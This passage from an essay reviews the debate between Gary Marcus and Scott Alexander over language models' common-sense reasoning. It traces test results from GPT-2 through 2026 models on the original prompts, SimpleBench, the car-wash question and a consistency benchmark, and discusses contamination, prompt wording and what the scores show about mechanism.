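Marcus replied to Alexander's post the next day. He accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and that some of his examples no longer produced failures, but he denied that anyone had solved the general problems behind them. The 2020 article had sorted GPT-3's failures into kinds, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he thought new failures of every kind would still be easy to find. He believed the newer models had been trained on more text and matched longer patterns, with "zero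 qualitative change". He offered to bet that GPT-4 would fail in the same ways.

In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined the bet because he expected Marcus to win it, but he disputed what the failures proved. GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and reasoned noticeably better. By a count Alexander called irresponsible, the human brain is a thousand times larger than GPT-3. He asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 40%, a later model should not reach 100%. Marcus couldn't name a kind of problem that such models would never solve, and he agreed that each model solved more than the last.

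The percentages were hypothetical, and two points are weak evidence of a trend. But Alexander claimed only that the failures leave the question open, and he was right. He put the odds at close to 50-50 that a big enough network would develop a model of the world without anyone building one in.

Marcus's distinction between examples and general problems is also fair, since fixing the dry-cleaner question doesn't fix object tracking. But he didn't say how rare the failures would have to become before he counted a problem as solved. Someone can find new mistakes of the same kind in a model whether it errs half the time or once in a thousand tries, though that difference matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

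Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old. She scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%, which would be 11 and 9.5 out of the fifteen prompts in his first post. He argued that nobody would conclude from her wrong answers that she lacked a model of the world, and that wrong answers therefore can't show that GPT-3 lacks one. The comparison used only one child and one grader, so it is more an illustration than an experiment.

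Alexander drew a similar lesson from the Soviet psychologist Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. Asked what color the bears there are, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander read this as a sign that formal logic is a learned skill, built on top of something more like pattern-matching. But it seems to show only that the man, who knew how the world worked, wouldn't reason from a stranger's premises. His answer is weak evidence of what he was able to work out.

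Alexander ended with checkable forecasts, including a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, by a standard such as beating a ten-year-old.

### Size or tuning

In the full title of his first post, Alexander credited size with solving the flubs, and he called the model he used a bigger version of GPT-3. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a line of models that Ouyang and colleagues had made by instruction-tuning GPT-3 without making it larger. The newer model had therefore received a kind of training that the 2020 model never had, whatever else had changed, and the improvement can't be credited to size.

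The 2022 continuations look like the work of a tuned model. GPT-3 repeatedly finishes the story's sentence and then gives advice. After you spill coffee by stirring it with a pen, GPT-3 recommends a fork or a chopstick. After the lawyer settles on the bathing suit, it discusses what a court might tolerate. A base model could match the tone of a comic story without mentioning that swimwear is unsuitable for court, but training a model to be helpful encourages such warnings. The old GPT-3 may therefore have had some of this knowledge already, with tuning bringing it out. That would fit the complaint that the 2020 prompts read like fiction, but the re-runs can't confirm it.

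Testing the effect of size would require giving the same prompts to small and large models with the same training, and testing the effect of tuning would require giving them to one model before and after tuning. None of the published re-runs did either. The closest comparison for size is between GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of 2020, both base models. The contributor to *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* retried Marcus's GPT-2 examples by questioning a simulated Stephen Hawking, and noted that Branwen had already retried them more thoroughly, with the same good results. But the Hawking set-up changed the prompts as well as the model, so that retry can't isolate the effect of size.

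Later models may also have been trained on the prompts themselves. Marcus raised this possibility in his reply, noting that OpenAI kept its training data secret. The full re-run is the best evidence against it, at least for text-davinci-002. The complete list of prompts had been online since 2020, with comments explaining many of the right answers, including what Violet should see in each eclipse and that Jack will make you take the top back. GPT-3 still got the eclipses wrong, and when a prompt had Penny say "He will make you", it continued "buy him a top", so any attempt by OpenAI to patch these examples worked very badly.

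The evidence for one prompt goes beyond a single run. In 2020, GPT-3 failed twice on a story in which Alexander, a child out for a walk, points out a cat to his friend Chloe. It succeeded in the June 2022 re-run. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis mentions that GPT-3 got about ten other examples using that story right around the same time. He left them out because he was collecting failures.

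### GPT-4 and after

In the spring of 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong gave GPT-4 the fifteen prompts from Alexander's first post, the nine from GPT-2 and the six from the magazine. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it got all of them right. The user had first told GPT-4 to complete the prompts in 50 words or less, an instruction the 2020 model never received. A model with a 50% chance on each prompt would get all six of the magazine's right only once in 64 tries, so this looks like a real advance on those six. However, the user was the only grader and didn't test the rest of the list, including the prompts about eclipses and soup.

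Commenters immediately asked whether the prompts had been in GPT-4's training data. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had included Marcus's questions on purpose, since everyone there knew about them. Another thought it more likely that the prompts had come in with the rest of the web, and doubted that this would help, because the pages mostly showed GPT-3's bad continuations. This commenter argued that a model that read "GPT-3 wrote this, how stupid" and learned to answer better would be doing something cleverer than copying word patterns. That is a good argument, but the commenter overlooked how many good answers were online by then, including several that Alexander had printed and forty from Davis and Marcus. Another participant reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. This is the right kind of check, but it used far too few examples.

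GPT-4 didn't settle the question of size either. In *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or training data, so outsiders could not explain its successes or predict where it would fail.

Nobody appears to have published a run of the full 2020 list on ChatGPT, GPT-4 or any model from 2025 or 2026. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests from mid-2022 to October 2024 on mathematics, science problems, poetic meter and other subjects, but not on the old prompts. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, tried OpenAI's o1 on newer questions from Marcus. It also describes the fifteen earlier prompts as GPT-3 failures, although nine of the failures were GPT-2's. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus grants that more recent models no longer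 make the same specific mistakes, but he doesn't give a score.

Anyone could now run all 80 prompts in an afternoon. Failures would still be informative, especially on the eclipse prompts, but a perfect score would be hard to interpret because the prompts have been online for six years, many with the right answers alongside.

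## New everyday-reasoning tests on later models

In June 2022 Marcus made a forecast that didn't depend on the old prompts. He wrote that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He assumed that GPT-4 would have basically the same design as GPT-3 and more data. He allowed that it might make fewer absurd mistakes per attempt, and that making it fail might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one.

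Alexander expected the same and declined to bet, so no one had to define how many failures would count as "many." Outsiders also couldn't check Marcus's assumption about GPT-4's design because OpenAI kept it secret. The forecast was about new prompts, so the LessWrong user's perfect score on fifteen old ones doesn't count against it.

SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, provides better evidence. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, got 25.1% of them right, while guessing would get about 17%. The SimpleBench team aimed for questions that were hard for the models of the day, so the score doesn't measure how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use. But Marcus was right in his forecast, which was only that failures would be easy to find.

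### Davis's cow, and what he tested next

Shortly before the forecast, GPT-3 users had become excited about a new technique, adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt. This got the model to write out intermediate steps, which raised its scores on some well-known problem sets. Marcus asked Davis to take a look, and on his first try Davis found a question on which the technique failed. He wrote that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that burying the cow takes a few hours and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

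*Some more GPT-3 Experiments* gives several rewordings of the question. GPT-3's answer to one was that a vet might revive the cow with CPR and a defibrillator. In another, Davis specified that he meant alive in the literal sense of eating grass and giving milk, and GPT-3's answer had the cow decompose and then rise on Judgment Day. But when he asked *whether* the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 answered no, so it could produce the relevant fact. The word "when" presupposes that the cow will come back, and GPT-3 usually accepted that premise. This is a bad trait in an adviser, but it is different from lacking the information that death is permanent. GPT-3 also gave two answers to a question about how much milk a dead cow would produce in the next week: none if you think about it logically, and 49 gallons if you think about it mathematically.

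Davis also added the phrase to the four eclipse prompts from 2020, and GPT-3 failed them all again. In one prompt, Violet is on the near side of the Moon during a solar eclipse. GPT-3 answered that she would see the Earth's black disk in front of the Sun, which is the view during a lunar eclipse. Davis described the collection as somewhat cherry-picked for failure, "but not very drastically".

Davis's later tests mostly covered math and science rather than everyday reasoning. In August 2023 he and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on how GPT-4 did on math and science problems with two plug-ins, Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter, which let it pass calculations to other software. Davis tested OpenAI's o1-preview on math and science in October 2024, and in July 2025 he tried three recent versions of ChatGPT on 20 handcrafted problems from high school and introductory undergraduate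 math. He and Marcus also wrote about image generators that put objects together wrongly. That is closer to everyday reasoning, but drawing a bicycle is a different task from answering a question about one. For everyday reasoning in text after 2022, we have to rely on other people's tests.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six possible answers, on space, time and social situations, including trick questions. According to *SimpleBench*, Epoch AI's description of the method, each model normally answers every question five times at temperature 0.7, and its score is the average. The human score is 83.7%.

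In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later took first place, still just below the human score. The newest figures come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, which copied the leaderboard on September 8 and says it could not recheck the original.

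| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.1% | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 62.4% | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | SimpleBench, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | Tabbit, September 2026 |
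| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | Tabbit, September 2026 |

The September figures predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.1 passed the human score by only three points, too small a lead to make much of. The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, its margin of error is about five points either way, before allowing for differences between people. The rise from 18% to 87% is far too large for this kind of error to explain.

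The standard prompt describes the models as experts at reasoning who always pick the most realistic answer, which is a useful hint on a test full of trick questions. Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 no such hint in most of their runs.

Part of the rise came from reasoning models, which companies train to write out intermediate steps before answering. On the November 2025 SimpleBench leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 18.9% and its "Thinking" version 30.7%, while Kimi K2 scored 26.3% and its "Thinking" version 39.6%. SimpleBench already prompted models without this training to think step by step, so the gains probably come from more than the instruction Davis tried on the cow problem.

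But these are separately released versions that may differ in other ways, and some results on the same leaderboard suggest that other differences matter too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.4% with its thinking mode and 44.9% without it, both higher than o1-preview. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored only 18.1%. Reasoning training seems to have helped some models a lot, but a model with that training could still do little better than guessing if it was weak in other respects.

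### The car wash

In early 2026 a much shorter test spread online. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 meters away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Many leading models recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) prints one model's reply, which calls the question "trickier than it sounds" but recommends walking unless the person has trouble getting around.

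In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich ran the car wash question through Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, posted under the name felix089, that 11 of the 53 answered correctly on a single run. When each model answered ten more times, only five were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never right.

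Wunderlich also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them said to drive, which is surprisingly low for a supposedly obvious question. Some people presumably answered without reading carefully, and others may have noticed that the question never says where the car is. Most models still did worse, and careless reading of that kind doesn't explain why a model would answer "walk" ten times out of ten.

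One question is a thin basis for judging a model, so it helps that *The Model Says Walk* (2026) added two others with the same structure. In one, the speaker needs to fill the tank at a gas station 50 meters away, and in the other, to replace a flat tire at a shop 80 meters away. Each of the three questions was phrased six ways, for a total of 18 prompts. Six of the seven models preferred the right answer only 9 times out of a combined 108, and the larger models weren't consistently better. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was right on 16 of 18. But it scored 22.1% on SimpleBench, not much above guessing, so doing well on these car questions is weak evidence of everyday reasoning in general.

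The prompt's wording mattered as much as it had in 2020. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried six prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. Given only the question, the model never answered correctly. Telling it about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%. Telling it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised the rate to 85%. Jo argues that this order made the model state the goal before it reached a conclusion, and that stating the goal made it clear that the car had to come along.

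*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the next version, Sonnet 4.6, suggests that this fix is less reliable than it looked. In a check, the four steps on their own produced the right answer in all 100 runs. When the same steps appeared inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model was right in 0 and 6 runs out of 20. Marcus and Davis's complaint about wording therefore still applied six years later, since adding other instructions could make a previously successful wording fail.

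These results cover models up to early 2026. The question is now so well known that a later model could answer it correctly because it has read about it, which is also why the 2020 prompts are no longer good tests.

### Right once and right every time

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark that deals with both problems, secrecy and consistency. The benchmark, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 elementary prompts, some with images. In one, the model is given a picture of several coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them (four). Most of the prompts are private, so companies can't easily train on them.

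The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that under the strict rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly four times each, 16 answers in all.

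On single tries, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 96.8%, while human raters averaged 90.8%. Under the strict rule, Astra got 92.4% of families right, Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

The best model makes a mistake on about one try in 45, compared with one in eleven for people on the same questions. That failure rate is low, but still too high for anyone who needs the right answer every time. The strict scores have no human equivalent, because nobody asked the raters the same things 16 times. If a person's mistakes fell at random, someone who was right 90.8% of the time would complete only about 21% of families, so it would be unfair to read Astra's 92.4% as falling short of human reliability.

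Astra's mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. By the same arithmetic, if they fell at random, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would complete about 70% of families, and Astra completed far more. Kelly and colleagues also report that the five best models could solve every family at least some of the time. Users can therefore expect quite reliable answers to most simple questions but persistently unreliable answers to a few kinds, and they may not know which kinds.

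The exam has two limits as evidence about common sense. First, Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a more systematic version of Marcus and Davis's AI Dungeon filter, and it likewise means the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary life. Second, the exam mostly tests other skills. Only four of the 136 families test common sense and physical reasoning, and two more test cause and effect. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions, made up 73% of wrong answers.

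Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these visual errors than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture can still reason from the wrong facts, even when it reasons for longer. The smaller gain on visual errors fits the results from SimpleBench, whose questions are all text and whose scores rose steeply as reasoning models arrived.

### What the scores can't show about mechanism

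Marcus had attributed the improvements through 2022 to longer pattern-matching, without any "cognitive models of the world". He made an exception for hybrids that combine a language model with explicit symbolic rules. He wrote that he could retire if language models on their own ever stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world.

He didn't say how to tell whether a model that answers every question correctly has a working picture of the world or an enormous stock of patterns. The car wash question can help distinguish them, because the two should behave differently when the distance changes. Someone who pictures the errand sees that the car has to be at the car wash, however far away it is, while someone relying on the habit of walking to nearby places would be more inclined to drive as the distance grew.

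*The Model Says Walk* tested this by measuring how strongly each of seven models favored "walk" over "drive" at many distances, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance should decide. The two curves had the same S-shape in every model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97 for the car wash. Hiding or contradicting the distance pushed every model toward driving. Changing the goal, the part that makes driving necessary, had smaller effects in different directions.

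This is much better evidence for something like Marcus and Davis's account than anything in the 2020 article. They had guessed that "You are now dead" came from an association between phrases. In this study, the researchers varied one cue at a time and found that the answer depended on the wrong cue.

GPT-OSS-120B answered the car wash question correctly, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It leaned toward driving from the start, and distance still affected the decision when it should have had no bearing on it. Most of the models did something similar when the question was how far to carry a heavy purchase. They were right at every distance tested, so an ordinary benchmark would have scored them as fully correct, even though distance still influenced their decisions despite the goal.

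Jo's experiment is harder to reconcile with Marcus's view. When given a four-step instruction that contained no facts about cars, Sonnet 4.5 went from never recommending driving to recommending it 85% of the time. The model must already have had what it needed to connect washing a car with bringing it to the car wash. A defender of Marcus could reply that "drive" becomes a more likely word once the model has written down that the task is to get the car washed. That reply may be correct, but it could explain away any success, so it needs independent support.

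Reading the steps a model writes out is also a poor way to find out how it got its answer. In one of the two longer prompts in the follow-up, six of the 20 answers recommended driving, but only two of those six mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Five other answers mentioned this but didn't clearly recommend driving. The scoring relied on matching phrases, so it may have misclassified some answers, but the correct answer and the correct reason still often appeared without each other.

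A direct test would have to check whether anything in the network's internal activity tracks where the car is, and whether changing that part changes the advice. *The Model Says Walk* measured only the models' preferences between answers, so it can show what the answers depended on but not what the networks represented. Its results for seven models also can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which might answer the same questions correctly with a flat distance curve, or with the old curve shifted far enough that it no longer causes mistakes.
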